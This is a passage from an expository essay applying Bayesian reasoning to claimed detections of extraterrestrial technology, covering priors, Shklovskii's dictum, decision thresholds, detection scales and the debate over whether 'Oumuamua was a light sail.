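To get each result, we multiply the prior by the likelihood and divide by the sum of the four products. For the flicker, the civilisation's product is 0.0009 × 0.01, or 0.000009, and the sum is 0.00109, which gives 0.8%. For the primes, the civilisation's product is the same but the sum is only 0.0000091, which gives 98.9%.

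The flicker makes a civilisation about nine times more probable than it was, but only because it is strong evidence against the known processes. The probability they lose goes to the other three explanations in proportion to their priors, and the unknown mechanism receives nearly all of it. Even ruling out the known processes completely would raise the probability of a civilisation only to 0.9%. Arguments by elimination are weak for this reason. To raise the probability further, astronomers would need evidence that distinguishes a civilisation from an unknown natural mechanism.

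The primes provide such evidence. The civilisation's prior and likelihood are the same in both cases, but the primes are 10,000 times less probable than the flicker under an unknown mechanism. The unknown mechanism and the unknown law together have 99.1% of the prior probability not assigned to known processes, which is far above Kipping and Wright's limit of 9.1% but below the limit of 99.9% for an L of 10,000. The final odds are 90 to 1 in favour of a civilisation.

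Foote, Sinhadc and colleagues (2022), in *False positives and the challenge of testing the alien hypothesis*, argue that a confident claim to have found life needs either a strong prior for life or a sign with no false positives. The example suggests that this is slightly too strict, because its prior is weak and false positives are possible, but they are rare enough to support a confident claim. *Comparative biosignatures with systemic retrievals* (2025) makes a similar point, that on planets where life seems improbable, a signal that differs enough from what a lifeless planet would produce can outweigh the low prior.

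*Life on the Edge* (2025) rewrites the seven-level scale in terms of probability. Its fourth level requires a very low probability that the signal occurs and life is absent, which is the same product of prior and likelihood we calculated for each natural explanation. The paper describes showing how life could have produced the data as "the cherry on the cake". For the primes, this description understates the importance of the likelihood under the civilisation explanation. If a civilisation had only one chance in 100,000 of sending the primes, instead of one in 100, the final probability that a civilisation sent them would be 8%.

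The result is also sensitive to the probability that a known process, such as a hoax or a human transmitter, would produce the signal, since people also know the prime numbers. If that probability were one in 100,000 instead of one in a billion, the probability of a civilisation would fall from 98.9% to about 50%. Astronomers who received such a signal should therefore check for hoaxes before considering undiscovered physics.

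### Justifying a low likelihood for an undescribed mechanism

The figure of one in a million for the unknown mechanism needs justification, and Vickers and colleagues doubt that anyone can responsibly provide it in a poorly explored subject. They would answer "We just don't know; we haven't done the research" if asked how probable a strong mixture of oxygen and methane is without life. Choosing 0.5 would express only a personal opinion. Allowing every value from 0 to 1 would make the result nearly useless. For example, if life had a prior probability of 10% and produced the mixture half the time, the probability of life given the mixture could be anywhere from about 5% to 100%.

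Kipping worked out what happens if researchers survey many planets and refuse to estimate how often something other than life produces the sign they are looking for. Suppose that this rate could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and that the same is true of the fraction of planets where life produces the sign. Suppose also that the telescope never makes a mistake and finds the sign on all N planets. The Bayes factor in favour of life is then:

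1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

This sum grows extremely slowly. If 25 out of 25 planets show the sign, the Bayes factor is only 3.9, and reaching a factor of 10 takes 12,366 planets. With another standard way of representing ignorance, which puts more weight near 0 and 1, reaching 10 takes about 44 trillion planets. However many planets show the sign, it remains possible that lifeless planets always show it.

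Setting an upper limit on the rate of false positives greatly reduces the number of planets needed. A limit of 90% requires 14 planets, 99% requires 83, and 99.9% requires 461. Kipping considers such limits hard to defend, since nobody could say why the rate might reach 99.9% but not 99.99%, which would require 2,165 planets. This objection seems right for a gas like oxygen, because planets are complicated and an unknown process might be very common on them. It is less convincing for signs that we have some positive reason to think nature almost never produces.

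Kipping's solution is to divide the planets into two groups, so that life should be more common in one group but false positives are equally common in both. With 12 planets in each group, 40 of the 169 possible pairs of results would be strong evidence for life. In all of them, one group has at least seven more positive results than the other. An unknown process that affects both groups equally would be unlikely to cause such a difference, so nobody needs to describe the process or estimate its rate. Kipping admits that it is difficult to find groups that differ in life but not in false positives. Any feature that makes a planet better for life may also change its chemistry.

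A single strange signal cannot be divided into groups, and its rarity does little to help choose between a natural and an intelligent explanation, because it lowers both likelihoods. If astronomers have watched three million stars and seen nothing else like it, they have learned that unknown natural processes hardly ever produce such a signal, but also that civilisations hardly ever do.

Physics can sometimes limit a whole class of mechanisms. In a cloud of hydrogen at 10 kelvin, the atoms move at different speeds, which spreads the gas's natural radio line near 1,420 MHz over about 3,000 hertz. In 2024, according to Kipping, Méndez and colleagues proposed that cold hydrogen clouds can amplify this line and may have caused the "Wow!" signal, which was less than about 10,000 hertz wide. A signal one hertz wide would be much harder to explain this way. Atomic motion poses the same problem for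 every mechanism that relies on ordinary gas, including those nobody has thought of. It does not rule out a mechanism that avoids such gas, so it justifies a lower likelihood but not zero.

An argument from known physics also gives no evidence against an unknown law. If we give the unknown law a 0.01 probability of producing the primes and leave the other figures in the table unchanged, the probability of a civilisation falls from 98.9% to 89%. A civilisation remains the most probable explanation because the unknown law's prior is only one in 10,000.

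The justification for a low prior is strongest when we can specify the pattern without looking at the signal. Kipping's example is a laser whose pulses write out π to 100 places in binary. Chance would hardly ever produce these digits, or any other pattern of 100 bits chosen in advance. An unknown mechanism might always produce them, but it would be one of about 10<sup>30</sup> equally specific mechanisms, one for each possible pattern. Unless we have an independent reason to expect nature to favour π, that mechanism should get only a tiny share of the prior for unknown mechanisms. A civilisation that wanted to attract attention would have some reason to choose π, because anyone who studies circles can recognise it.

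The same reasoning would fail for a signal that merely repeats at regular intervals. Orbits and rotation commonly produce regular repetition, so an undescribed natural mechanism might well produce it too, as happened with the first pulsar.

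## Deciding what to investigate first and what to announce

What astronomers should do depends on more than how probable an explanation is. In the example with four candidate explanations, an odd flicker raised the probability of a civilisation to 0.8%. That is far too low to justify an announcement, but it may be high enough to justify another night at the telescope. Much of the debate about such decisions concerns an older rule stated without probabilities.

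### Natural until proven otherwise

In 1971 Soviet and American scientists met at Byurakan, in Armenia, for the first international conference on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Iosif Shklovskii, one of the Soviet organisers, argued there for a cautious search. In the proceedings, published in 1973, the physicist Freeman Dyson fully supported Shklovskii's rule that "every object must be assumed natural until proven otherwise". Carl Sagan called extraterrestrial intelligence "the explanation of last resort, when all else fails".

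All three took the search seriously. Dyson had proposed looking for the waste heat of the structures now called Dyson spheres, and Shklovskii and Sagan had considered whether Phobos was an artificial satellite. They wanted to stop researchers from attributing unexplained observations to aliens. Clément Vidal thinks they also wanted to set their field apart from the study of UFOs. He adds that such a strict rule may have been necessary to make the field respectable.

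The dictum is ambiguous, because "assumed natural" could refer to the order of work, to what is probable, or to the proof a team needs before it announces a civilisation. Vidal points out that "natural" is ambiguous too. If it means "obeying physical laws", the dictum is trivially true, since a civilisation also obeys them. If it means "without life or intelligence", we need a way to tell whether either is present, and he complains that defenders of the dictum generally don't give one. That is fair, but anyone who rejects the dictum needs such a test just as much.

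### Whether the rule hides real civilisations

In his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association the same year, Lewis White Beck predicted that we would call alien artefacts natural. He thought the fate of the Martian canals gave little reason to trust claims about large structures. But in the passage Ćirković quotes, Beck also grants that the comparative simplicity of two such hypotheses is "an inexact notion", and that either may seem more plausible at different times.

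Stanisław Lem described a related problem in his novel *Fiasco*. Future astrophysicists have enough hypotheses to explain every kind of emission without assuming a sender, and the more theories they have, the harder it becomes to prove that a signal is intentional. Lem was being somewhat ironic, but Malcolm Longair was serious when he remarked on the limitless ingenuity of theorists.

Lem's paradox applies to some new theories but not to others. Suppose theorists divide a 99% prior for natural explanations among ten theories. If they invent another ninety, they have to divide the same 99% among a hundred. A signal becomes harder to attribute to a civilisation only if the new theories raise the total probability that nature would produce it. The theory of spinning neutron stars did this for regular radio pulses, and it had independent support because the pulses slowed down as it predicted.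 A theory adjusted to fit one signal, without other support, deserves only a tiny share of the prior and changes very little. The main danger is that astronomers will stop looking as soon as any natural theory fits.

The Hungarian astronomer Iván Almár thought Shklovskii's dictum was logical but not constructive, because nobody can tell when astronomers have run out of natural explanations. His objection is decisive if "proven otherwise" means ruling out every natural explanation, but much weaker if it only means showing that natural explanations are very improbable. In the example of a signal that encodes prime numbers, an unknown natural mechanism remained possible, but its probability was only 1.1%.

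The discovery of pulsars shows the risk of the stricter reading. Vidal and colleagues report that the team delayed the announcement until it could offer a physical mechanism. The delay did no lasting harm because the pulses were natural. A team that applied the same policy to a transmission from an intelligent source would either keep waiting for a natural mechanism that did not exist or publish a wrong one.

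In 1991, Vladimir Rubtsov proposed giving natural and artificial explanations equal status from the start of any search for alien engineering. He argued that ordinary astronomy never needs an artificial explanation, because researchers replace each failed natural hypothesis with another natural one. Under his proposal, researchers would develop both kinds of explanation side by side until one gradually displaced the other.

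Nikolai Kardashev's complaint was about where people search, though he is sometimes counted on the same side. *Close Encounters of the Philosophical Kind* (2016), another essay by Ćirković, quotes Kardashev's charge of "Terrestrial Chauvinism". Kardashev thought searchers were looking for civilisations at our own level around the nearest stars, where they had almost no chance of finding one, and that they would make no progress until they changed their initial concepts. Someone could follow this advice and look for far more advanced civilisations while still applying Shklovskii's dictum to everything they found.

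### Equal attention and equal probability

Vidal's "astrobiological stance" is to assume, until somebody proves otherwise, that a phenomenon may be either natural or artificial. We should then choose the explanation that best accounts for past observations and predicts new ones. He rejects the attitudes that he and his colleagues later called "nature-of-the-gaps", which leads to false negatives, where we overlook a real civilisation, and "alien-of-the-gaps", which leads to false positives, where we report one that isn't there.

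The dispute is about how much probability natural and artificial explanations should each start with, since few people would object to considering both. Wright (2021), in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, reports that Vidal and Avi Loeb have argued for "very flat priors", which treat the two as about equally probable at first.

Suppose a survey finds 10,000 anomalies, of which ten are artificial. All ten have a certain feature, such as a very narrow range of frequencies, and so do 1% of the natural ones. That 1% is about 100 anomalies, so an anomaly with the feature has a 10/110, or about 9%, chance of being artificial.

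An astronomer who starts from even odds will multiply them by the Bayes factor of 100 and conclude that each of the 110 has a 99% chance of being artificial. Announcing them all would produce about 100 false alarms. An astronomer who refuses to consider artificial explanations will miss all ten civilisations. Someone who starts from the true rate of one in 1,000 can investigate all 110 and announce nothing yet. Rubtsov's proposal is reasonable if equal status means testing both explanations properly, but not if it means giving each a starting probability of one half.

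Assigning even odds to every anomaly in the survey amounts to expecting 5,000 artificial objects. Even odds are therefore not a neutral way to represent ignorance of the true rate, although defenders of flat priors can reply that nobody knows that rate.

Wright's position is between Shklovskii's and Vidal's. He welcomes papers that propose unlikely artificial explanations, provided they reason soundly and preferably say how to test the idea. He also distinguishes the claim that our prior for something is too low from the claim that a particular object is an example of it. For example, he once thought an earlier technological species on Earth was almost impossible, because he assumed it would have left obvious traces. A paper by Gavin Schmidt and Adam Frank convinced him that it might not have. His prior is still low but no longer very close to zero, although nobody has found any sign of such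 a species.

Researchers do not all have to follow the same policy. Vidal and colleagues quote the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who wrote that science would cease if everyone treated each anomaly as a crisis, but that there would be few revolutions if nobody took risks in responding to them. Wright similarly wants some fraction of the field's work to be risky. A few people can develop artificial explanations while most work on natural ones, even if they all agree about the probabilities.

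### Stars that might be feeding

Vidal has applied his stance to objects that most astronomers do not find mysterious. In some binary stars, a white dwarf, neutron star or black hole pulls gas from its companion, and gravity seems enough to explain this. Centauri Dreams' *A Test Case for Astroengineering* (2014) describes his suggestion that some of these systems are civilisations, or even living things, that feed on stars. He calls them "starivores". His analogy is a river, which flows downhill naturally but can also drive a hydroelectric power station. A process that occurs in nature may still be under someone's control in a given case.

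The analogy is sound, but we recognise a power station because it has a dam and turbines, which a river lacks. If a controlled binary star looks exactly like an uncontrolled one, the Bayes factor is 1 and observing it doesn't support the hypothesis that a civilisation controls it. Occam's razor also applies more directly here than it does to an anomaly, because a natural explanation already seems sufficient.

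Vidal predicts that astronomers should find planets that slowly draw matter from their stars, because an early starivore should live on a planet much less dense than a white dwarf. Finding such planets would be better evidence if he could also show that natural planets hardly ever do this. A reader of the Centauri Dreams article suggested looking instead for binary stars that lose energy in a way their motion doesn't explain, which comes closer to looking for the machinery that would extract the energy.

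Wright says that hypotheses of this kind may be hard to test and that many people may see no reason to propose them. But he sees some merit in well-grounded work on them, since nobody would want to miss a civilisation because astronomers had mistaken it for something natural.

### When a check is worth its cost

In *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?*, Szocik and Loeb (2026) separate the decision to investigate a hypothesis from belief in it. They accept that a hypothesis can be respectable and still too weak to justify telescope time. They call an object a candidate when its properties justify specific tests of the competing explanations, regardless of which explanation is probably true.

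If p is the probability of a civilisation, V the value of finding it and c the cost of a check that would certainly reveal it, the check is worth making when:

p × V > c

If there is a 0.1% chance that a civilisation caused the observation, and discovering it would be worth 10,000 times the cost of the check, the check's expected value is 0.001 × 10,000, or ten times its cost. The check would break even at a probability of one in 10,000. If the probability were still 0.1% but the check had only a 50% chance of recognising a real civilisation, its expected value would fall to five times its cost. A check that cannot distinguish a civilisation from a natural mechanism is worth nothing for this purpose.

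This calculation is easy to abuse, because a large enough V can justify checking anything. But telescope time is limited, so the check has to compete with other uses of the same night. If another candidate has a 1% chance of being artificial and would take as much telescope time to test, it should come first. Szocik and Loeb would also stop prioritizing an object once natural explanations account for it or further work is unlikely to produce useful evidence.

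A natural result can be valuable too. If it is worth B, the condition becomes:

p × V + (1 − p) × B > c

When B is greater than c, the check is worth making even if p is zero. Wright credits Dyson with the advice that every search for civilisations should produce something interesting even if it finds none. For example, follow-up observations of the interstellar comet 2I/Borisov showed that it was unusually rich in carbon monoxide. If searches are planned this way, people with very different priors can agree to make the same observations, so much of the dispute about priors is unimportant in practice.

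The order of work also depends on how long each test takes. The table lists three possible causes of a hypothetical signal and the time needed to test each conclusively.

| Possible cause | Probability | Hours needed | Probability per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference or a faulty instrument | 90% | 1 | 90% |
| A natural mechanism that requires new models | 9.9% | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| An alien transmitter | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% |

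Astronomers should start with the highest number in the last column to find the cause with the least work on average. That means looking for interference first and then for a transmitter, even though a natural mechanism is 99 times more probable than a transmitter. This order saves only about an hour on average, so the traditional order does little harm when the source is a star that will still be there next year, but it could do much more harm when the source is an object leaving the solar system.

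Szocik and Loeb also cite the nineteenth-century doctor Ignaz Semmelweis, who noticed that far more women died after childbirth in one ward than in another. He linked the deaths to doctors who came from dissecting corpses without washing their hands properly. Handwashing reduced the deaths before anyone had a germ theory to explain why. This is a good example of acting on a pattern without understanding its cause, but Semmelweis could test a simple remedy on many patients, while astronomers may get one brief look at a single object.

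### Extraordinary claims and extraordinary evidence

Sagan popularised the maxim that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". Wright considers it essentially a paraphrase of Bayes' theorem, since a claim with a very small prior needs strong evidence. Suppose we want final odds of 100 to 1. If the prior odds are even, a Bayes factor of 100 is enough. If they are 1 to 1,000, we need a factor of 100,000, and if they are 1 to a million, we need 100 million.

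Ćirković rejects the maxim. He argues that claims about extraterrestrial intelligence need as much evidence as any other scientific claim, because they are claims about the physical universe, like those about the Higgs boson. In his view, only human history and culture make them seem extraordinary.

Part of this disagreement is over what "as much evidence" means. If it means the same final odds, Ćirković is right that a civilisation should not have to meet a higher standard than a new particle. But reaching the same final odds from a lower prior takes a larger Bayes factor, so he is wrong if he means that equally strong observations should always be enough. He would need to show that the prior for a civilisation is as high as for other claims, which does not follow from aliens being physical.

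His criticism does apply to people who call a claim extraordinary just because it sounds like science fiction. A claim can sound strange without being improbable, and, as Lane argued about alien spacecraft, it may not conflict with any established theory. The evidence doesn't have to be exotic. Five independent observations that each have a Bayes factor of 10 have a combined factor of 100,000. Measurements that share one faulty clock aren't independent, so their factors can't simply be multiplied.

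Sagan's maxim is a standard for accepting claims, not a reason to refuse an easy check. Wright thinks it should apply most strongly when researchers believe they have found a real signal, because they are then most likely to fool themselves. He also warns that years of false alarms can lead people to dismiss every candidate without examining it.

### The odds needed for an announcement

An announcement can go wrong in two ways. Let F be the cost of announcing a civilisation that does not exist, and M the cost of staying silent about one that does. Announcing is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when:

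p / (1 − p) > F / M

The odds on a civilisation must therefore exceed the ratio of the two costs. This is also one way to choose the odds that Kipping and Wright's criterion starts from. The same rule applies to smaller steps, with different costs. The costs in the table are invented and measured in nights at the team's own telescope.

| Decision | Cost of acting if there is no civilisation | Cost of not acting if there is one | Act if the probability is above |
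|---|---|---|---|
| Look again | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Ask other observatories to look | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Announce a discovery | 100,000 | 1,000 | 99% |

Given these losses, the odd flicker's 0.8% probability of having an intelligent source is high enough to justify another look but slightly too low to justify an international campaign. The prime numbers, at 98.9%, fall just short of the threshold for an announcement.

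Silence does less harm in the last row because the team can keep checking and announce the discovery later. It would do more harm if the source were fading and only a public appeal could bring in enough telescopes. Even then, the team could ask for observations without claiming to have found intelligent life.

Szocik and Loeb mention that false alarms can cause unnecessary public concern and damage the credibility of the whole field. Wright worries that other astronomers will refuse to share their expertise if they expect the searchers to keep "crying wolf". For instance, a planetary scientist might not want to help search Mars for artefacts if the likely result is another article about a rock that looks like a face. Early false alarms can therefore make a real discovery harder to confirm.

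Wright recommends that teams decide before a search begins what evidence they would need, because otherwise they may lower their standard when an exciting signal arrives. He also thinks the first evidence may be a puzzling "Huh?" signal that researchers argue about for years or decades after it becomes public. In that case, there would be no single day on which the odds clearly became high enough.

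### The 2026 detection protocol

Searchers have had an international protocol for such situations since 1989. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025) reports that the International Academy of Astronautics adopted a shorter version in 2010 and set up a group to revise it in 2022. The current version, the academy's *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), is dated 1 June 2026. It covers evidence of technology beyond Earth, including physical artefacts and heat from large structures. It does not apply to extraterrestrial life in general or to unidentified anomalous phenomena in Earth's atmosphere.

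Anyone who thinks they have found such evidence should first try to confirm it, ideally with several facilities, more than one organisation, and different instruments and methods. They need not disclose this work until they have confirmed the discovery, but they may need to say something earlier to stop rumours. They should label speculation as speculation. If a candidate they have reported turns out not to be extraterrestrial, they should say so promptly.

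A detection is confirmed only when the other investigators involved agree on it and the discoverers consider the degree of certainty credible. The discoverers or their institution should then promptly inform the public, the scientific community and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. They should also produce a peer-reviewed report with the underlying data, and store the data in at least two places. Nobody should reply to the civilisation before international consultations take place.

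The Declaration gives no figure for the required certainty. This leaves much to the judgement of people who would become famous if the claim were true, although the need for consensus provides some protection. A fixed figure might not help much, because two teams with different priors could calculate very different probabilities from the same data. Requiring different instruments is more useful because it reduces the probability of an instrumental fault, regardless of a team's priors about aliens. It does much less to rule out an unknown natural mechanism, which every instrument would record equally well.

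In a press release, the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) calls Sagan's maxim the Declaration's "core tenet", though the Declaration doesn't contain the phrase. Michael Garrett, who chairs the committee responsible, says in the same release that deepfakes and automated misinformation have made unverified claims more dangerous. Under the new text, institutions should protect their researchers, and scientists may decline to speak to the media.

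### Scales for claimed detections

Scientists have also designed scales to tell the public how seriously to take a claim. Almár, the critic of Shklovskii's dictum, and the astronomer Jill Tarter introduced the Rio scale in 2000. Forgan, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rio 2.0*, revised it. The score R is the importance of the signal, Q, multiplied by its credibility, δ:

R = Q × δ

Q is higher if the source is close, if we could communicate with the senders, and if they know about us. Credibility is the product of three probabilities: that the signal is real, that the instrument did not produce it, and that its source is neither natural nor human. Because δ is usually tiny, the scale also converts it to a score called J:

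J = 10 + 2 log<sub>10</sub> δ

A J of 10 means certainty, and each two-point drop divides the probability by ten. Suppose a signal is certainly real, has a 50% chance of not being an instrumental fault and, if it isn't one, a 0.2% chance of being neither natural nor human. Then δ is 0.001 and J is 4. If the signal came from a star several hundred light-years away and we couldn't understand it, and the senders almost certainly didn't know about us, Q would be 1 and R 0.001. Forgan and colleagues say that no current signal, including the "Wow!" signal, scores above 1 on R.

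R multiplies probability by importance, though it is easy to mistake for a probability alone. Under the scale's rules, a signal from another galaxy has a Q of 0 if we cannot understand it and its senders know nothing of us, so its R is 0 even if astronomers are certain that it is artificial. R is useful for deciding how much attention a signal deserves, as in the calculation for a check, but J is a better guide to whether the claim is true.

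Forgan and colleagues also try to standardise the vocabulary. To astronomers, a "detection" means only that a signal rose above the noise, but the public may take it to mean a discovery. Forgan and colleagues suggest calling a signal "verified" once a second, independent instrument has measured it, and a "candidate" once researchers have shown that no instrument caused it. A candidate may still have a natural or human source. *Life on the Edge* warns that the seven-level scale for claims about extraterrestrial life may also mislead lay readers, who may confuse confidence that a signal is present with confidence that life produced it.

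*The Loeb Scale* (2025) proposes a scale from 0 to 10 for interstellar objects, based on the Torino scale for asteroids that might hit Earth. According to *Quantitative Mapping of the Loeb Scale* (2025), level 0 is for objects that resemble known comets or asteroids. Level 4 is a "critical threshold", where the anomalies are strong enough that researchers must consider technology alongside natural explanations. Level 10 is for confirmed technology that threatens our existence.

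*Evolving the Loeb Scale* (2025) describes how to calculate the level. Researchers rate each property of an object from 0 (fully natural behaviour) to 1 (most anomalous). They combine the ratings into a single score, giving extra weight to certain pairs of anomalies, and can revise it as new data arrive.

Such a score measures how far an object departs from what astronomers expect of natural ones. To turn it into a probability, they would also need a prior for a civilisation and an estimate of how often a civilisation's objects would look like this. Szocik and Loeb insist that the levels are not probabilities, and warn that presenting them as "alien likelihood" could cause false alarms. The names of the levels make that mistake easy, since the same scale runs from unusual comets to confirmed technology.

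*Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) considers a separate scale for these objects premature. Astronomers had confirmed only three when Szocik and Loeb wrote, too few to show how often natural ones would reach level 4. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory may find a new one every few months, so astronomers could eventually measure that rate.

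## Working through the interstellar objects 'Oumuamua and 3I/ATLAS

Astronomers have confirmed only three interstellar objects. 2I/Borisov, discovered in 2019, looked like an ordinary comet. Avi Loeb has argued that the other two, 'Oumuamua and 3I/ATLAS, might be artificial. Nobody detected gas or dust from 'Oumuamua, but 3I/ATLAS gave off plenty of both.

### What astronomers measured at 'Oumuamua

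The Pan-STARRS1 telescope in Hawaii found 'Oumuamua on 19 October 2017, when it was already leaving the solar system. It had passed the Sun on 9 September at 0.26 times Earth's distance from the Sun. *The Natural History of 'Oumuamua* (2019), a review by 14 astronomers, collects the main measurements. The object had approached the solar system at 26 kilometres per second. Its orbit had an eccentricity of 1.20, and the Sun's gravity cannot hold an object whose orbit has an eccentricity above 1. Within a month of its discovery, 'Oumuamua was 100 times fainter, so astronomers had little time to study it.

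No telescope could resolve 'Oumuamua's shape. Its brightness varied by more than a factor of ten as it tumbled, roughly every eight hours. The review team inferred from this that its longest axis was at least six times its shortest. Both a cigar and a pancake fit the data, but the team preferred the cigar because a pancake would produce such brightness changes only in rather special orientations. Wright and Desch (2023), in *'Oumuamua*, thought the pancake more likely. So did Loeb (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Artificial Origin for 'Oumuamua*, citing an analysis that put the probability of a disc-like shape at about 90%.

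'Oumuamua also strayed a few tens of thousands of kilometres from the path it would have followed under gravity alone. Its extra acceleration away from the Sun was 4.9 × 10<sup>−6</sup> metres per second squared at 1 au, a little under a thousandth of the Sun's pull, and it weakened with distance. Comets accelerate in this way because sunlight turns their ice to gas, which pushes them as it escapes.

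But telescopes detected no coma, or cloud of gas and dust, around 'Oumuamua. One model of the push required the release of 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> molecules of carbon monoxide per second at 1.4 au. The Spitzer Space Telescope could have detected 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> per second at 2 au, about a twenty-fifth of what the model implies at that distance. 'Oumuamua could have released no more than about two grams of fine dust per second. The limits on water were much weaker, since the radio search would have missed even 35 times the amount that the push required. No observation could have detected dust grains a millimetre or more across.

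### The light-sail argument

If escaping gas did not push 'Oumuamua, perhaps sunlight did. Bialy and Loeb (2018), in *Could Solar Radiation Pressure Explain 'Oumuamua's Peculiar Acceleration?*, worked out what sort of object sunlight could push that hard:

acceleration = pressure of sunlight × area / mass

At 1 au, sunlight exerts a pressure of about 4.6 × 10<sup>−6</sup> newtons per square metre on a dark surface. Dividing this by 'Oumuamua's measured acceleration gives a mass of 0.93 kilograms per square metre. A sheet of ordinary material with that mass per square metre would be between 0.3 and 0.9 millimetres thick. Bialy and Loeb calculated that it could travel about 30,000 light-years through the thin gas between the stars before slowing down much.

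In 2018, Shmuel Bialy and Avi Loeb concluded that 'Oumuamua might be a new kind of thin material made by an unknown natural process, or something artificial such as a light sail. By 2021 Loeb was much less open to a natural explanation, writing that "nature does not make thin objects".

The push on 'Oumuamua weakened with distance from the Sun in a way that does little to favour a sail over a comet. The push from reflected sunlight on a sail should fall with the square of that distance. The push from evaporation on a comet also depends on sunlight, so it should weaken at a similar rate. Wright and Desch report that the measured push fell with distance raised to a power between 1.5 and 2, which is close to both predictions.

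Bialy and Loeb described two artificial explanations for 'Oumuamua, a piece of drifting debris and a working probe aimed at us. A probe would explain why Pan-STARRS found such an object so soon. If such objects arrive at random, the discovery suggests there are about 10<sup>15</sup> per star, which Bialy and Loeb said was at least 100 times more than theorists had predicted. Debris does not solve this problem because, as Wright and Desch point out, it would also require about 10<sup>15</sup> drifting sails per star.

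Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Observable tests for the light-sail scenario of interstellar objects*, calculated that gas and magnetic fields would push a freely tumbling sail about 100 au off course over 3.3 light-years. A probe aimed to pass 0.26 au from the Sun would therefore have needed to steer, but 'Oumuamua was tumbling as though nobody controlled it. Supporters of the light-sail explanation can argue that it was a probe or that it was debris, but they cannot combine the probe's aim with the debris's lack of control.

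The number of interstellar objects implied by the discovery is also a weak reason to favor a probe. With a single detection, the average number of detections expected from the same search could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6. The review team added that nobody knows how the mass of interstellar objects is divided between large and small ones. Changing the assumed division altered their estimate of the number of objects by many orders of magnitude, and several plausible assumptions matched the number implied by the discovery.

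The supposed sail would also have been a poor one. Bialy and Loeb compared it to the solar sail on the Japanese spacecraft IKAROS, but that sail is about 0.007 millimetres thick, at least 40 times thinner than the one they proposed for 'Oumuamua. Curran (2021), in *'Oumuamua as a light sail*, calculated that sunlight could bring an object like 'Oumuamua to only about 0.6 kilometres per second, so it would take two million years to reach the nearest star. Curran seems to have applied the acceleration measured for 1 au at 0.26 au, where it would have been about 15 times stronger. Correcting this raises the speed to 2.4 kilometres per second and shortens the journey to about half a million years. Such a sail would still be a poor way to send a probe, but this objection does not apply to debris or to a craft that some other engine had launched.

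### Loeb's one in a trillion

In his book *Extraterrestrial*, Loeb estimated how rare a comet with all of 'Oumuamua's features would be. *Arguing About Extraterrestrial Intelligence* quotes the passage. He gives odds of one in a million for the shape, rotation and brightness together. He supposes that one comet in 1,000 keeps a steady spin while it gives off gas, and that the absence of sudden jerks in its motion is another one-in-1,000 coincidence:

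1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000,000

Loeb also says that a comet whose gas our instruments could not see would be rare, but he does not multiply by a separate factor for that. The astrophysicist Paul Sutter, reviewing Loeb's book for *Inference* (2021), complained that Loeb never says how he reached his estimates. This is a little unfair, because Loeb does show the multiplication, but he does not show where the individual factors come from.

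#### Whether the features are independent

Multiplying these factors is correct only if comets with one of the features are no more likely than other comets to have the rest. A steady spin and a smooth path are probably correlated, because both are expected if gas leaves a body evenly across its sunlit side and unlikely if it bursts from a few jets. Suppose one comet in 1,000 gives off gas evenly and every such comet has both features. The probability of both is then one in 1,000 rather than one in a million, and the product rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion.

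It is not clear that 'Oumuamua's acceleration was smooth or that its spin was steady. Wright and Desch say that astronomers measured its position too rarely to tell whether the acceleration was smooth, and Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis in which its rotation period grew by about 0.3 hours a day. Researchers also disagree about how escaping gas would have affected the spin. Roman Rafikov calculated that enough gas to cause the acceleration would also have made 'Oumuamua spin so fast that it broke apart. His result applies to a jet fixed at one place on the surface. Other researchers found that a jet that always came from the spot most directly facing the Sun would produce the observed tumbling without breaking the object.

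#### Whether Loeb chose the features afterwards

Every object is extremely improbable if we describe it in enough detail, so when somebody multiplies the probabilities of an object's features, it matters how they chose those features. Imagine that astronomers check 20 independent properties of an ordinary comet, and that each has a 5% chance of looking odd. The chance that three or more will look odd is about 7.5%. If somebody then picks three odd ones and multiplies their probabilities, the comet will seem to be a one-in-8,000 object.

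Loeb's product leaves out 'Oumuamua's ordinary features. Its surface was reddish, like those of many comets and some asteroids. Nearly eight months before the discovery, Toni Engelhardt and colleagues had published a prediction of the most probable orbit for an inactive interstellar object, and 'Oumuamua's orbit was close to it. The match is good evidence for a natural origin, because nobody could have adjusted the prediction to fit.

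In his 2021 paper, Loeb counts the object's speed as another anomaly. Before the Sun's gravity affected it, 'Oumuamua was moving slowly relative to the average motion of nearby stars, and he says that fewer than one star in 500 moves so slowly. But the comparison with all stars is misleading. Young stars move more slowly by this measure, and planetary systems eject most of their comets early on. The Sun's gravity also draws slow objects inwards more effectively, which makes us more likely to notice them. The relevant figure is the fraction of detectable comets that move this slowly, which must be higher than one in 500.

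It is similarly hard to say how strange the shape was. Bialy and Loeb called it unprecedented, but *Research Programs Arising from 'Oumuamua Considered as an Alien Craft* (2021) describes a ratio of 6 to 1 as large "but not unprecedented". Astronomers have studied few bodies only 100 metres across, and a handful of known asteroids vary in brightness about as much as 'Oumuamua did. But the review team admitted that no model had yet produced such an extreme shape in a natural and consistent way.

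### What a tumbling sail would look like

If Loeb's figure of one in a trillion were correct, it would be the likelihood of the observations for an ordinary comet, which tells us little until we know their likelihood for an artefact. Zhou and colleagues calculated part of that second likelihood by modelling a thin, rigid sail tumbling through the solar system. Such a sail would become too faint to see whenever it turned edge-on to us or to the Sun. Telescopes detected 'Oumuamua in all 55 follow-up observations over about seven weeks, but the modelled sail had only a 0.4% chance of being visible every time. It also had a less than 1.5% chance of varying in brightness as little as 'Oumuamua did.

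We should not multiply these two percentages, since both depend on how the sail was turning. Sunlight would also push a tilted sail sideways, but the measured direction of the push differed from the model by only about 1.5 standard deviations, which is weak evidence. A crumpled or curved sail might fit the data better than a flat one. When Wright and Desch wrote, nobody had published a detailed model of such a sail that fits the data, so its likelihood is unknown.

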